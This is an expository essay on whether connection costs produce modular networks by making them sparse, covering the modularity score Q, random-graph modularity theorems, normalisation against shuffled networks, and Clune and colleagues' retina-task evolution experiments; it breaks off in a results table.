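# Sparsity as an explanation for why connection costs produce modular networks

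## The argument and the terms it uses

A network is a set of nodes and the connections between them. The nodes might be genes that switch one another on and off, neurons in a brain, or units in an artificial neural network. A connection means that one node affects another. The density of a network is the share of possible connections that exist, and its sparsity is one minus the density. A network with 13 of 28 possible connections has a density of 0.46 and a sparsity of 0.54. Biological networks tend to be both sparse and modular. In a modular network, the nodes fall into groups (modules) with many connections inside each group and few to the rest of the network. *Mutation Rules and the Evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems* (Friedlander et al., 2013) gives protein domains, gene regulation and the organs of the body as examples of modularity.

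The evolution of modularity is hard to explain. A modular organism can change one part without disrupting the others, but that advantage builds up over many generations, while natural selection acts on the current one. In simulations, networks that evolve for performance alone are usually not modular. Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, found that a penalty on connections was enough to make simulated networks modular. One explanation is that the penalty makes networks sparse, and sparse networks are more often modular whatever task they perform. Another possibility is that the modules come mostly from the structure of the task, and the penalty only removes connections that were hiding that structure.

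### How to score modularity

The usual score is Q, which Newman and Girvan (2003), in *Finding and evaluating community structure in networks*, introduced. Take some division of a network into groups. Q is the share of connections that fall inside the groups, minus the share that would fall there by chance. Fortunato and Barthélemy (2006), in *Resolution limit in community detection*, write it as

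$$Q = \sum_{s} \left[ \frac{l_s}{L} - \left( \frac{d_s}{2L} \right)^2 \right]$$

where L is the number of connections in the whole network, l_s is the number inside group s, and d_s is the sum of the degrees of the nodes in that group. (A node's degree is the number of connections it has.) The subtraction is there for a reason. Without it, the best division would always be a single group holding every node, since that group contains all the connections. With it, the single group scores 1 − 1 = 0.

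For example, suppose two groups of four nodes are each fully connected, with six connections inside each group, and one more connection joins the groups, for a total of 13. The degrees in each group add up to 13, because each of the six inner connections has two ends in the group and the joining connection has one. Each group therefore has 13 of the network's 26 connection ends, so its chance term is (13/26)² = 1/4, and Q = 2(6/13 − 1/4) ≈ 0.42. Newman and Girvan report that Q typically falls between about 0.3 and 0.7 in networks with strong community structure, with a maximum of 1.

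If k connections join the groups in this example instead of one, the score becomes 12/(12 + k) − 1/2. Four joining connections give 0.25 and twelve give 0. With all sixteen in place, every node is connected to every other and this division scores −0.07. A completely dense network like this one can't be modular, because its best division is the trivial one that puts every node in a single group and scores 0.

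A sparser network is not always more modular, though, because Q depends on which connections are removed as well as how many. Starting from the original 13 connections, removing one from inside each group and keeping the joining connection lowers Q for the same division slightly, to 0.41. Removing only the joining connection raises Q to 0.5.

Researchers rarely know the right division in advance, so they use an algorithm to search for the one with the highest Q. This search finds a positive Q even in many random networks, so some researchers use a normalised score that compares Q with its value in randomised networks with the same number of nodes and connections and the same degrees. *Geometry and Geography of Complex Networks* (2025) recommends checking Q against other methods of finding groups, particularly in networks with no clear communities.

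Another limitation of Q is that it describes only a network's wiring, not whether the modules match the separate parts of a task. That property, known as functional modularity, is what most people want Q to measure. A network could have two clearly separate clusters that each do an arbitrary half of every part of the task.

### Evolution with one objective or two

An evolutionary algorithm starts with a population of networks, often random ones. It scores each network on a task, picks the better ones as parents, and fills the next generation with copies that have small random changes, such as an added connection, a removed connection, or a different connection strength. It repeats this process, sometimes for tens of thousands of generations. If performance is the only objective, two networks that do the task equally well are equally likely to be chosen as parents, regardless of how many connections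 they have.

A connection cost adds a second objective. Clune and colleagues write that in organisms these costs include building and maintaining connections, sending signals along them, and signal delays. The best evidence for selection on wiring comes from nervous systems and blood vessels; the case for gene networks is more speculative. In Clune and colleagues' simulations, the cost was normally the sum of the squared lengths of all connections, but in one variant it was the number of connections. The variant is a cleaner test of sparsity because a penalty on length also favours links between neighbours, which might produce clusters independently of sparsity.

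Clune and colleagues used Pareto dominance to trade off performance against connection cost, which avoids having to choose weights for adding the two together. One network dominates another if it is no worse on either objective and better on at least one. Suppose network A gets 95% of answers right with 20 connections and network B gets 95% with 30. A dominates B. If network C gets 97% with 40 connections, then neither A nor C dominates the other, and both are candidates to survive.

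Clune and colleagues wanted performance to matter more than connection cost, so their algorithm considered the cost only 25% of the time, at random, and otherwise compared networks on performance alone. *Evolving morphology automatically reformulates the problem of designing modular control* (Bernatskiy and Bongard, 2018) used a simpler version that discards every dominated network in each generation and refills the population with mutated copies of the rest.

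With this kind of connection cost, a dense network will stay in the population if it outperforms every network with a lower cost. But among networks that perform equally well, selection favors those with lower costs. In the strict form of the rule, a network with a very low cost can survive even if it performs badly, because no other network has a lower cost.

### The sparsity explanation

Livingston and colleagues (2016), in *Modularity and Sparsity*, call the idea the "modularity–sparsity hypothesis" and credit it to Clune and colleagues. As an argument it has three premises:

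1. A connection cost lowers the number of connections.
2. Sparse networks are more often modular than dense ones.
3. Search under a cost therefore spends its time where modular solutions are common.

The conclusion is that modularity rises.

Each step of the argument has some support. Clune and colleagues found that low-cost random networks were more likely to be modular, regardless of performance. When they imposed a connection cost, their populations also moved from high-cost, non-modular networks to low-cost, modular ones. The argument also has the advantage of not requiring modularity to be useful in itself. Espinosa-Soto (2018), in *On the role of sparseness in the evolution of modularity*, points out that modularity concerns how a mechanism is put together, not what it produces, so it cannot raise fitness directly and something else has to bring it about.

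Results from a different kind of network fit that point. *Evolutionary Optimization Reveals Structural Constraints on Reservoir Architecture for Spatiotemporal Chaos* (2026) examined evolved reservoirs, recurrent networks that forecast chaotic systems. Across the population, prediction error had a correlation of only 0.08 with Q and −0.07 with connection cost. The evolved reservoirs settled at intermediate levels of modularity, and the paper argues that such levels work best. Linear correlations would miss a peak of that kind, but these give little reason to expect performance to rise steadily with modularity.

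The weak step in the argument is from the second premise to the third. The second premise concerns the probability that a network is modular given that it has a certain sparse density, while the third concerns that probability for only the networks of that density that also solve the task. The two probabilities are not guaranteed to be close.

Sparse networks that solve a task could look very different from typical sparse networks, because working networks are so rare. For their main task, Clune and colleagues generated more than two billion networks at random, and the best of them gave the right answer for 62 of 256 input patterns. Evolution routinely found networks that got 93% or more of the patterns right.

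The difference can go in either direction. If a task forces every part of the network to coordinate with every other, the sparse solvers may all be too interconnected to divide into modules. A connection cost then drives evolution towards a region with few or no modular solutions. In *Choice of robot morphology can prohibit modular control and disrupt evolution*, Bernatskiy and Bongard (2017) constructed a robot for which no controller made of disconnected modules can solve the task, and they warn against assuming that a modular solution exists.

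Now suppose the task splits into two independent halves. The solution with the lowest connection cost needs no connections between the halves, so a cost on connections removes them and leaves two modules. All three premises may be true in this case, but sparsity explains little, because the modules follow the two halves of the task. Someone who measured only density and Q would still see connections fall and modularity rise, as before. Separating the two accounts requires comparing networks of equal density, changing the task while holding the cost fixed, or checking whether the modules match the parts of the task.

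The benefits that people attribute to modules are ambiguous in a similar way. Networks under a connection cost often evolve faster, and this may be because evolution can improve each module separately. But modular networks also tend to have fewer connections, and Bernatskiy and Bongard note that the speed could come from having fewer things to search over. They treat the connection cost as a bias that steers the search toward where good solutions are assumed to be. This bias helps when the assumptions behind it hold and can do harm when they fail.

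### Rival causes, and the roles left for sparsity

A leading rival explanation is that modules evolve when the overall goal keeps changing while its sub-goals stay the same. This idea goes back to Kashtan and Alon's 2005 experiments, and *Guiding Neuroevolution with Structural Objectives* (2019) summarises it. The other main rival explanation is selection against harmful links between parts. Espinosa-Soto and Wagner argue for it in gene networks in *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity* (2010).

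When a gene network already produces one pattern of active genes and selection begins to favour an additional pattern, some genes must be in the same state in both patterns and others must switch. Strong links between the steady genes and the switching genes interfere with this, because a steady gene controlled by switching ones will tend to switch too. Selection removes such links, leaving two modules.

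In both rival explanations, particular links are harmful because of where they run. Under a connection cost, as Espinosa-Soto observes, *any* link is slightly harmful. This makes the sparsity explanation simple, but hard to believe as a complete account of functional modules, because a penalty that ignores where links run would have to produce a very specific pattern of wiring. Clusters can arise by chance, but chance gives no reason for them to match the structure of the task.

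Sparsity might still matter a great deal, and Espinosa-Soto separates three roles it could play. It could be sufficient for the modularity researchers observe. If so, evolved or natural networks should be about as modular as random networks with the same number of connections, and finding that they are consistently more modular would count against the claim.

Sparsity could be necessary for modularity, meaning that modules never evolve in dense networks. *Why don't the modules dominate* (2018) cites this view when it explains a mutation rule that keeps simulated gene networks sparse. Repeated failure to evolve modules at high density, even under pressures that reliably produce them in sparse networks, would be evidence for the claim. A single well-documented population that becomes modular and stays dense would refute it.

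Sparsity could instead amplify some other cause of modularity, such as selection for an additional gene pattern. That cause would then raise modularity at every density, but more where connections are few. To show this, an experimenter has to vary both the density and the other cause. Sparse networks without the other cause should be only slightly more modular than randomly wired networks of the same density, while dense networks with it should still gain some modularity. Sparsity's possible roles are compatible to some extent, and its role may well differ between a gene network and a robot's controller.

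### Why researchers on agent foundations ask

Some of the interest in this question comes from agent foundations, a branch of AI safety research that studies what goals and agents are in general. In *Evolution of Modularity* (2019), John Wentworth observed that organisms have separate lungs and digestive tracts, while simulated evolution usually produces a mess. Wentworth favoured changing goals as the explanation, and concluded that a system's modules come to match those of its environment. Wentworth also gave the ribosome, which builds proteins in cells, as an example of the converse. The requirements on it hardly ever change, and most of its pieces have no obvious function of their own.

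McDougall, Avery and Bushnaq (2022), in *Project Intro: Selection Theorems for Modularity*, considered the question with AI systems in mind. A selection theorem, in their sense, would specify which structures a process such as evolution or training will produce. They wanted one for two practical reasons. People seem to understand a task by breaking it into parts, so a modular network should be easier to interpret. And if an agent's goals were in a separate module, people might be able to find and change them.

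In their first experiment, they tried to reproduce the neural-network half of Kashtan and Alon's work but got non-modular networks whether or not the goals changed. They had altered some details of the original set-up, however, and considered the question still open. The connection-cost result then interested them more, and they planned to replicate it too. They also wondered whether modern image-recognition networks, which apparently show some modularity by default, contain something equivalent to a connection cost.

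McDougall, Avery and Bushnaq also had concerns about Q, partly because two connections can cancel each other out, so the number of connections between two parts of a network is a poor measure of how much they communicate. The sparsity explanation strengthens this concern. If a connection cost raises Q only by reducing the number of connections, the modules need not correspond to any subtask or goal, and finding them would not help anyone understand or control the system.

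## Why sparse random networks score as modular

Suppose a network has eight nodes and four links, no two links share a node, and each linked pair counts as a group. The density is 4/28, or 0.14. All the links fall inside groups and each group has a quarter of the connection ends, so Q = 1 − 4 × (1/4)² = 0.75. That is slightly above the range that Newman and Girvan reported for networks with strong community structure, but it doesn't reflect any organisation, since the network has no task and its "modules" are just its links. McDiarmid and Skerman (2019) point out in *Modularity of Erdős-Rényi random graphs* that m separate links always score 1 − 1/m, the maximum for any network with m links.

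A complete graph on the same eight nodes, with all 28 links, scores 0. In a complete graph of n nodes, a group of a nodes contains a share a(a − 1)/(n(n − 1)) of the links. This is always a little less than (a/n)², the share expected by chance, so every group lowers the score of any split. According to a survey by McDiarmid and Skerman (2025), *Modularity and random graphs*, no eight-node network with 24 or more links can score above 0, whichever links are missing.

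At low density, the arrangement of the links matters much more. Four links that meet at one hub also have a density of 0.14, but they score 0. Of the 20,475 ways to place four links on eight nodes, 105 give separate pairs and 280 give a hub, so neither is typical. To know whether sparse networks are usually modular, we need the scores of randomly wired ones.

### Chance clusters

Researchers had been finding modules in real networks and attributing them to evolution. In *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks* (2004), Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral objected that this reasoning assumed, without checking, that random graphs have low modularity. They explained why sparse networks score as modular for the simplest kind of random graph, the Erdős–Rényi graph. In this graph, each pair of nodes is linked with the same probability p, independently of all other pairs,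 so there are no built-in groups.

Guimerà and colleagues give the example of a random graph with 200 nodes and p = 0.02, which has about four links per node and 400 links in total. If you divide the nodes at random into seven equal groups, each group will have about 8 internal links, and Q will be about 0. But there are more than 10¹⁵⁰ ways to divide them, so the best division scores much higher, even though any particular one is extremely unlikely to. Guimerà and colleagues estimated how many divisions of a typical random graph would reach a given number of internal links, then raised that number of links until they expected only one such division to exist. This gave about 36 internal links per group, which puts 252 of the 400 links inside groups, so Q is 0.63 − 1/7, or about 0.49.

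Sparse random networks score as more modular because their scores on a given division vary more, and an algorithm that searches for the best division picks from the top of the range. Espinosa-Soto scored the same arbitrary division in 3,000 random ten-node networks with 20 links and another 3,000 with 50. The average Q was almost exactly 0 in both sets, but the standard deviation was 0.101 in the sparse networks and 0.050 in the dense ones.

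### How the best score falls as links are added

McDiarmid and Skerman turned this into a theorem. In an Erdős–Rényi graph with n nodes, the average degree is about np. With a probability that approaches 1 as the graph grows, the best Q behaves as follows:

$$Q \to 1 \quad \text{for } np \text{ up to about } 1, \qquad \frac{a}{\sqrt{np}} < Q < \frac{b}{\sqrt{np}} \quad \text{for } np \ge 1,$$

where a and b are constants. (The first part requires the number of links to grow without limit, and the lower bound in the second requires p to stay below 1 by some fixed margin.)

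When nodes have fewer than one link on average, the graph consists of many small disconnected pieces, nearly all of them trees (graphs without loops). If each piece is treated as a group, as with the four separate links, no link crosses between groups, so the first term of Q is 1. The chance term is the sum of the squares of the pieces' shares of the links, which is tiny when no piece has a large share. A hundred equal pieces would give 100 × (1/100)² = 0.01, for a Q of 0.99.

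Around an average degree of 1, a giant piece forms that contains a sizeable fraction of the nodes. Q stays high just past this point. McDiarmid and Skerman prove that when the average degree is 1 + ε, Q is above 1 − (4ε)² for ε up to 1/4, so at a degree of 1.1 it is still at least 0.84. As the degree rises further, a good division has to cut through the giant piece.

The square root comes from chance differences in how a node's links are divided. If the nodes are split at random into two halves, a node with d links has about d/2 neighbours on each side, and the two counts typically differ by around √d. Moving the node to the side where it has more neighbours reduces the number of its links that are cut by an amount of order √d. This is a fraction of order 1/√d of its links, so Q is also of order 1/√d.

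The problem with this argument is that the nodes all move at once, and each move changes the count for others. McDiarmid and Skerman's proof avoids this with an algorithm called Swap. It puts odd-numbered nodes in one group and even-numbered nodes in the other, and holds a third of the nodes fixed. It takes the rest in pairs, one from each group, and swaps a pair whenever this puts more of their links to the fixed nodes inside the groups. Because it doesn't count links among the movable nodes, swapping one pair doesn't affect the decision about another. When the average degree is large enough, and the graph is not almost complete, this alone achieves a Q of at least 0.2√((1 − p)/np).

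The upper bound requires showing that no division does much better. Rybarczyk and Sulkowska (2025) show this in *New bounds on the modularity of G(n,p)* using elementary probability. They bound the chance that a given set of nodes has far more internal links than expected, then add up these chances over all possible sets. The total is negligible when the excess is of larger order than 1/√d.

### Checking the constants

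An actual prediction of Q requires the constant as well as the square root. In 2006, Reichardt and Bornholdt, in *When are networks truly modular?*, derived one using results from the physics of spin glasses, which are disordered magnets. Finding the best division of a graph is mathematically the same problem as finding the lowest-energy state of such a magnet. A random division into q equal groups cuts a known number of links, and the physics gives the number that the best division saves. Dividing the saving by the total number of links gives

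$$Q \approx 2\,\frac{U(q)}{q}\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}},$$

where U(q)/q is a constant that depends on the number of groups. It is 0.384 for two groups, peaks at 0.485 for five, and falls to 0.442 for ten. Five groups therefore give the highest Q, with a constant of 0.97.

For two groups, an older physics estimate for cutting a random graph in half, which Reichardt and Bornholdt also use, implies a constant of 0.7633. Dembo, Montanari and Sen later proved that the value is 0.76321 for large degrees, which agrees with the estimate to within its stated error. Rybarczyk and Sulkowska use the proven value as their lower bound. There is no such proof for 0.97. Guimerà and colleagues had estimated that Q falls with the −2/3 power of the degree, but McDiarmid and Skerman's theorem rules that out in favour of Reichardt and Bornholdt's −1/2.

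The following values are for large, sparse random graphs.

| Average degree | Predicted Q (0.97/√d) | Proved lower bound | Proved upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 16 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.29 |

The formula underestimates modularity in very sparse graphs. At a degree of 4, its prediction is slightly below the proved minimum. The gap is larger for random graphs in which every node has exactly three links, where the formula gives 0.56 but the true value, according to McDiarmid and Skerman's survey, is between 0.667 and 0.790. Reichardt and Bornholdt's second estimate, which halves the graph repeatedly for as long as Q keeps rising, fitted their simulations well. For a graph of 128 nodes with degree 16, it gives 0.262, compared with 0.227 from the simple formula.

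### A floor for every sparse network

These results describe typical random networks. The weak step in the sparsity explanation was applying them to networks that solve a task, which aren't typical. But some bounds on modularity hold for every network of a given degree, whatever it does.

The simplest lower bound on modularity comes from trees. A network of n nodes needs only n − 1 links to stay connected, which is about 2/d of the total when the average degree is d. If there are no enormous hubs, the tree formed by those links can be cut into many medium-sized pieces with few links lost, so Q is at least about 2/d, or 0.50 at degree 4. Agdur, Kamčev and Skerman (2023), in *Universal lower bound for community structure of sparse graphs*, prove a better bound for higher degrees, of order 1/√d, provided that nodes with far more links than average hold less than half of all the connection ends.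 Apart from a constant factor, this matches the score of a random graph. They conclude that random graphs have, in a sense, the lowest modularity achievable for their degrees, and that chance fluctuations aren't needed to explain their high scores.

This supports the sparsity explanation, at least for large networks. If a connection cost reduces a huge network to three links per node and no hubs dominate, Q will be about 0.67 or more, whatever the task. The guarantee weakens quickly as networks get smaller. When every node has three links, the survey's lower bound on Q is 2/3 − 2√(6/n), which is 0.51 for a thousand nodes, 0.18 for a hundred, and below zero for twenty. Agdur and colleagues' bound applies only when the tenth power of the average degree is small compared with the number of nodes, and with three links per node that power is 3¹⁰, or about 59,000. In a network of a few dozen nodes,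 a task could therefore still force the sparse solutions to be non-modular.

If every large network with three links per node scores above 0.6, then a score of 0.6 is not evidence that a network's modules correspond to anything it does.

### Density, degree and random pruning

All of these formulas depend on the average degree, while sparsity is usually measured by density. At a density of 0.1, a network of 21 nodes has an average degree of 2, and a network of 1,001 nodes has an average degree of 100. If the larger network were wired at random, its modularity would be only about 0.09. Within a single experiment, the number of nodes is normally fixed, so density and degree fall together and either can be used to measure sparsity. Comparisons between experiments need the average degree as well, because networks with equal density but different numbers of nodes have different average degrees.

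McDiarmid and Skerman describe what happens when a large network loses links at random, each with the same probability. Q stays close to its original value while the average degree remains high, and it can rise substantially only once few links per node are left. (An Erdős–Rényi graph is a complete graph thinned in this way.) So if a connection cost only removed links at random, a population of dense networks should gain little modularity at first and most of it late. A cost that raised Q markedly while nodes still had dozens of links would have to remove links selectively.

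In any network, removing a share x of the links changes Q by less than 2x, whichever links are removed. Pruning 5% of the connections therefore cannot raise Q by as much as 0.1.

### Local wiring

Density alone doesn't determine Q, even in large networks. McDiarmid and Skerman's survey describes two families of connected graphs whose densities both shrink towards zero. Q approaches 1 in the family made of fully connected clusters joined in a chain, but approaches 0 in the family of random graphs whose average degree keeps growing. *Graphon Colourings and Limits of Graph Partitions* (2026) explains why this can happen in sparse graphs. In large graphs whose density stays above zero, the large-scale pattern of link density determines Q. As density approaches zero, that pattern becomes zero everywhere in the limit, and graphs with this same limit can have completely different modularity.

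Locality is one property that can make a network highly modular. A random geometric graph scatters nodes at random in space and links those within a set distance of each other. The survey lists its modularity as approaching 1. If you divide the space into regions and treat each one as a group, only links near the borders connect different groups, and in a large space these are a small minority.

A ring is the easiest case to calculate. Arrange S nodes in a circle and link each one to its z nearest neighbours on either side. Guimerà and colleagues give the ring's modularity, Q, as 1 − √(2(z + 1)/S). With 10,000 nodes and z = 8, every node has 16 links and Q is 0.96. A random graph of the same size and degree scores about 0.24. Neighbourhoods in the ring overlap, so a node's neighbours are mostly neighbours of each other. Nothing in the ring is random, so chance fluctuations don't contribute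 to its score.

Random networks can score as modular even without a spatial layout. *Modularity of random intersection graphs* (Rybarczyk, 2025) studies networks in which nodes receive attributes at random and two nodes are linked if they share an attribute. If each attribute belongs to many nodes but most nodes have at most one attribute, Q approaches 1, even when the average degree is large. Q is similar to that of an ordinary random graph when each attribute belongs to very few nodes.

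The ring shows how much a penalty on connection length could raise Q even at constant density, so a rise in Q under such a penalty isn't by itself evidence that sparsity caused the increase.

### Correcting for sparsity

The usual correction is the normalised score, which Espinosa-Soto defines as

$$Q_N = \frac{Q - \bar{Q}}{\sigma},$$

where Q̄ and σ are the average and standard deviation of Q in 1,000 shuffled versions of the network. To shuffle a directed network, take two links, A→B and C→D, and exchange their ends to give A→D and C→B. After many exchanges the wiring is scrambled, but every node still has the same number of incoming and outgoing links. A normalised score of 0 means that the network is as modular as its shuffled versions are on average, and a score of 2 means that it is two standard deviations above them.

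Researchers must repeat the search for the best division in every shuffled network. McDiarmid and Skerman warn in their survey that comparing the original network's best division with random divisions of the same nodes, though easier, is likely to give a false positive. Random divisions score slightly below 0 on average in any network, so the best division of almost any network scores higher.

Espinosa-Soto tested the correction on the random ten-node networks described earlier. For the best division of each network, the mean raw Q was 0.278 with 20 links and 0.135 with 50, and the two distributions barely overlapped. Judged by these scores alone, the sparse networks would seem about twice as modular. The mean normalised scores were 0.008 and 0.052, with standard deviations close to 1, and the two distributions did not differ significantly.

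The raw scores also agree with the theory better than one might expect for such small networks. A gene in this model can regulate itself, so ten nodes allow 100 links, and the densities p are 0.2 and 0.5. In Reichardt and Bornholdt's formula, Q is proportional to √((1 − p)/p) at a fixed number of nodes. This factor is 2 at the lower density and 1 at the higher, so the predicted ratio of the scores is 2, and the observed ratio is 2.06. They derived the formula for large undirected graphs, so the close match may be partly luck, but wider fluctuations in sparse networks would produce this halving.

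The shuffles need to preserve each node's degree because random networks with equal density can still differ in Q. *Partitioning and modularity of graphs with arbitrary degree distribution* finds that the modularity of random graphs scales with the average of √k divided by the average of k, where k is a node's degree. If every node has 4 links, this ratio is 0.5. If 90% of nodes have 1 link and 10% have 31, the average is still 4, but the ratio drops to 0.36. If the shuffles didn't preserve degree, a network with a few big hubs would look less modular than it should.

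When a hypothesis predicts specific modules, scoring only the predicted division is a more sensitive test than searching for the best one. Reichardt and Bornholdt show how the search can hide real groups. They built networks of 128 nodes in four groups of 32, with 16 links per node. Chance would put about 4 of a node's links inside its own group. If the true number is 7, the groups are real but score only 7/16 − 1/4 = 0.19. A random network of the same density would be expected to score at least 0.227 on its best division, so the built-in groups score lower than accidental ones until nodes have about 8 internal links. On the predicted division, a random network would score about 0, and 0.19 would stand out. The search is most likely to hide real groups in sparse networks, where accidental groups score highest.

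### What the correction misses

A normalised score measures how surprising a network's modularity is, not how modular it is. The standard deviation among shuffled networks tends to shrink as networks grow, so the same excess over the shuffled average usually gives a larger network a higher score. For example, Espinosa-Soto examined a sea urchin gene network with 79 nodes, whose raw Q is 0.17 above its shuffled average, and a gene network from the root of the plant *Arabidopsis* with 11 nodes, whose raw Q is 0.18 above. Their normalised scores are 11.3 and 4.6, but this does not mean that the first network is more than twice as modular. For the same reason, it makes little sense to average normalised scores over networks of different sizes.

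The normalised score is also undefined when every rearrangement that preserves the nodes' degrees has the same Q. In the network of four separate links, every node has one link, so every such rearrangement is again four separate links with a Q of 0.75. The standard deviation is 0, and the normalised score is 0 divided by 0. A complete graph has the same problem. In less extreme cases the score is defined, but it excludes modularity that comes from the degrees themselves. If selection makes a network modular by breaking up its hubs, the score misses part of that change.

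Reported scores also depend on the search algorithm. Finding the best division of a network is computationally intractable in general, so each score is only the highest the algorithm found. Running the same algorithm on the shuffled networks helps, but Reichardt and Bornholdt caution that the algorithm's biases still affect the comparison.

For evolved neural networks, the most serious limitation may be that the shuffles ignore layers. Many of these networks are feed-forward, with links running only from each layer to the next. The usual shuffle keeps each node's degree, but it can connect an input directly to an output or link two nodes in the same middle layer. The chance term in Q similarly assumes that any two nodes can be linked, and McDiarmid and Skerman note that networks with two separate sets of nodes, or with directed links, need an amended version of the term.

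The error can occur in either direction. Suppose a network has two layers of four nodes, with every node in the first layer linked to every node in the second. It has 16 links, every node has a degree of 4, and its Q is 0. Two fully connected groups of four nodes, joined by four links that each use a different pair of nodes, also form a network with 16 links and a degree of 4 everywhere, but its Q is 0.25. A shuffle that ignores the direction of links can turn the two-layer network into this one, even though no two-layer network could be wired that way. The comparison then makes the two-layer network look unusually non-modular. A shuffle that preserves each node's numbers of incoming and outgoing links avoids this error, because nodes in the first layer have no incoming links and nodes in the second have no outgoing ones.

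A deep network has the opposite problem. With twenty layers of four nodes and every possible link between neighbouring layers, each input can reach every output and the network has no separate parts. Yet dividing it into four blocks of five layers gives a Q of 0.59, because links join only neighbouring layers and so mostly fall within a block. A random graph with as many nodes and links would have a Q of roughly a third. A shuffle that respected the architecture would exchange ends only between links that join the same two layers. It would change nothing in either of these networks, because both already contain every link their layers allow.

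## The retina experiments and the map of cost against modularity

Clune and colleagues took their main task from Kashtan and Alon's work on changing goals. A network receives eight inputs, which represent the pixels of a simple retina, four on the left and four on the right. Each half can show 16 patterns of black and white pixels, and eight of those count as an object, though the eight differ slightly between the halves. The network has to answer whether both halves contain an object. Its performance is the share of correct answers over all 256 possible input patterns.

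The task is modular because a network can solve each half separately and combine the two answers at the end. But a network can also mix all eight pixels from the start and still get every answer right.

The correct answer is "yes" for only 8 × 8 = 64 of the 256 inputs, so a network that always answered "no" would get 192 right, or 75%. Clune and colleagues report that the best of two billion random networks got 62 right, which is hard to reconcile with this baseline. They may have scored those networks in some other way, but as it stands the figure is poor evidence of how rare working networks are.

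Each network has three hidden layers between its inputs and its single output, with at most eight, four and two nodes. Links run only from one layer to the next, so a network can have at most 106 of them. In each generation, a new network has a 20% chance of gaining a link and a 20% chance of losing one, and its link strengths can also change slightly.

Clune and colleagues ran evolution 50 times with performance as the only objective and 50 times with a connection cost as well. Each run had a population of 1,000 networks and lasted 25,000 generations. The cost was the sum of the squared lengths of the links, and it affected selection only 25% of the time. Before calculating it, Clune and colleagues moved the hidden nodes to the positions that minimized this sum. Squaring penalizes long links heavily. A link that runs one unit up and one unit sideways adds 2 to the cost, while one that runs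 one unit up and five sideways adds 26.

### What evolved

The best network of each run had a median modularity (Q) of 0.42 with the connection cost and 0.18 without it. The 95% confidence interval was much wider with the cost (0.25 to 0.45) than without it (0.16 to 0.19), so the typical level of modularity under a cost is less certain than the fact that it rose.

To find out whether the modules matched the task, Clune and colleagues split each network into the two groups that gave the highest Q. In 56% of the runs with a cost, the left inputs fell in one group and the right inputs in the other. In 39% of the runs with a cost, the network contained one node whose output was always the correct answer for the left half and another whose output was always correct for the right. Neither result occurred in any run without a cost.

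The connection cost didn't reduce performance. The median network evolved with it got every input right, compared with 98% for the median network evolved without it. Clune and colleagues also took perfect networks of both kinds and changed the question to whether *either* half of the retina contained an object. Networks with the cost adapted in a median of 3 generations, compared with 65 for the others, although having fewer links to adjust may explain part of the difference.

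### The map

Clune and colleagues then searched for the best network at every combination of connection cost and Q. Their algorithm rewarded networks for performance and for being far from networks it had already found, with distance measured on a plane that had cost on one axis and Q on the other. This pushed the search into regions that ordinary evolution might never reach. They pooled 30 of these searches, kept the best network found at each point, and coloured the point by that network's performance.

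Networks with perfect performance appeared throughout the map, including many that were high-cost and non-modular. Selection for performance alone therefore creates no pressure to leave that region. Below a cost of about 125, however, perfect networks with lower costs were more modular, and those with the lowest costs were highly modular.

On the same axes, populations evolved with a connection cost moved towards the low-cost, modular region. Many of these runs ended among its highly modular solutions, but no run without a connection cost did. Some runs without a connection cost stayed in a high-cost part of the map where even the dedicated search had found no perfect networks, which may help explain their lower performance.

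The map contains only one network per point, so it doesn't show whether modular solutions are common at low cost, as the sparsity explanation requires. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, returned to the same task with a newer search algorithm that also keeps only the best network in each cell of the map. They point out that many different networks, perhaps infinitely many, can belong to the same cell. A cell marked as perfect could therefore represent any number of working networks, from one to billions.

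The original map is also less complete than it looks. Mouret and Clune report that the 30 searches varied greatly and that many found no high-performing networks in large regions of the map. A perfect score at some point may therefore come from one lucky search. Clune and colleagues described the map as a sample of how likely a search is to find a good solution in each area, but it keeps only the best result at each point, so it doesn't show how often the searches succeeded.

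To show that modular solutions are common at low cost, researchers would have to collect a representative sample of perfect networks with the same cost and count how many are modular. Even a thorough search for the best network at each point doesn't show how common modular solutions are.

The map does support a slightly different explanation. A connection cost pushes evolution towards the perfect networks with the lowest cost, and if those are all modular, evolution will end up with modular networks even if they are very rare. Clune and colleagues gave a similar account in their press materials, saying that modules evolve because modular designs have fewer and shorter connections. On this account, how common the lowest-cost networks are affects only how easily evolution can find them.

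The map doesn't show whether the lowest-cost solutions are modular because they have few links or because the lowest-cost way to solve this particular task is to keep the two halves separate until the end. Clune and colleagues found the same pattern in two logic tasks, but those tasks also split into separate parts, so the results don't distinguish between the two explanations either.

### Random networks with the same costs

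Random networks, which don't have to solve a task, provide better evidence about how common modular networks are. Clune and colleagues found that cost and modularity are inversely correlated in random networks, which suggests that the relationship on the map doesn't depend entirely on the task.

In *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (2015), Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues repeated this check more systematically. For every number of links from 11 to the maximum of 58, they generated 20,000 random networks with eight inputs and one output, requiring only that each input have some path to the output. Networks with lower connection costs again tended to be more modular. On the same plot, they then placed networks that had evolved on a different task, which combined pairs of inputs through a series of logic operations. All the networks evolved under a connection cost were in the low-cost,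 modular region, while those evolved for performance alone were spread over the high-cost, non-modular region.

This is roughly what one would expect if sparsity explained all of the modularity. However, Mengistu and colleagues report only which region of the map the evolved networks fell in. They don't report whether those networks had a higher Q than random networks of the same cost, and sparsity can't explain any excess over that baseline.

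In *The relative efficiency of modular and non-modular networks of different size*, Tosh and McNally (2015) found that among small to intermediate neural networks with the same low density, modular ones performed much better than non-modular ones. If that holds more widely, sparse networks that solve a task should be more modular than sparse networks in general. But it may not hold for every kind of small network, because in a more detailed comparison at small size, one of the two non-modular designs beat the modular one.

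Evolution can also greatly reduce networks' connection costs without making them more modular. In the evolved reservoirs of *Evolutionary Optimization Reveals Structural Constraints on Reservoir Architecture for Spatiotemporal Chaos*, the average connection cost fell from about 68 to 29 while the average Q stayed within about 0.002 of zero. These results don't directly test the sparsity explanation, because connection cost was not an objective and the study used a different algorithm to find groups.

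### Is it length, or the number of links?

The left pixels are next to one another in the retina, as are the right pixels, so a penalty on length might produce the two groups even without sparsity. Clune and colleagues tested this in two ways: by counting links instead of measuring their length, and by shuffling the positions of the inputs at the start of each run.

The results for the link-count cost come from the supplement to Clune and colleagues' preprint.

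| Selection for | Median Q | Left and right inputs in separate groups | Separate nodes that solve each half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance only | 0.18 | 0% | 0% |
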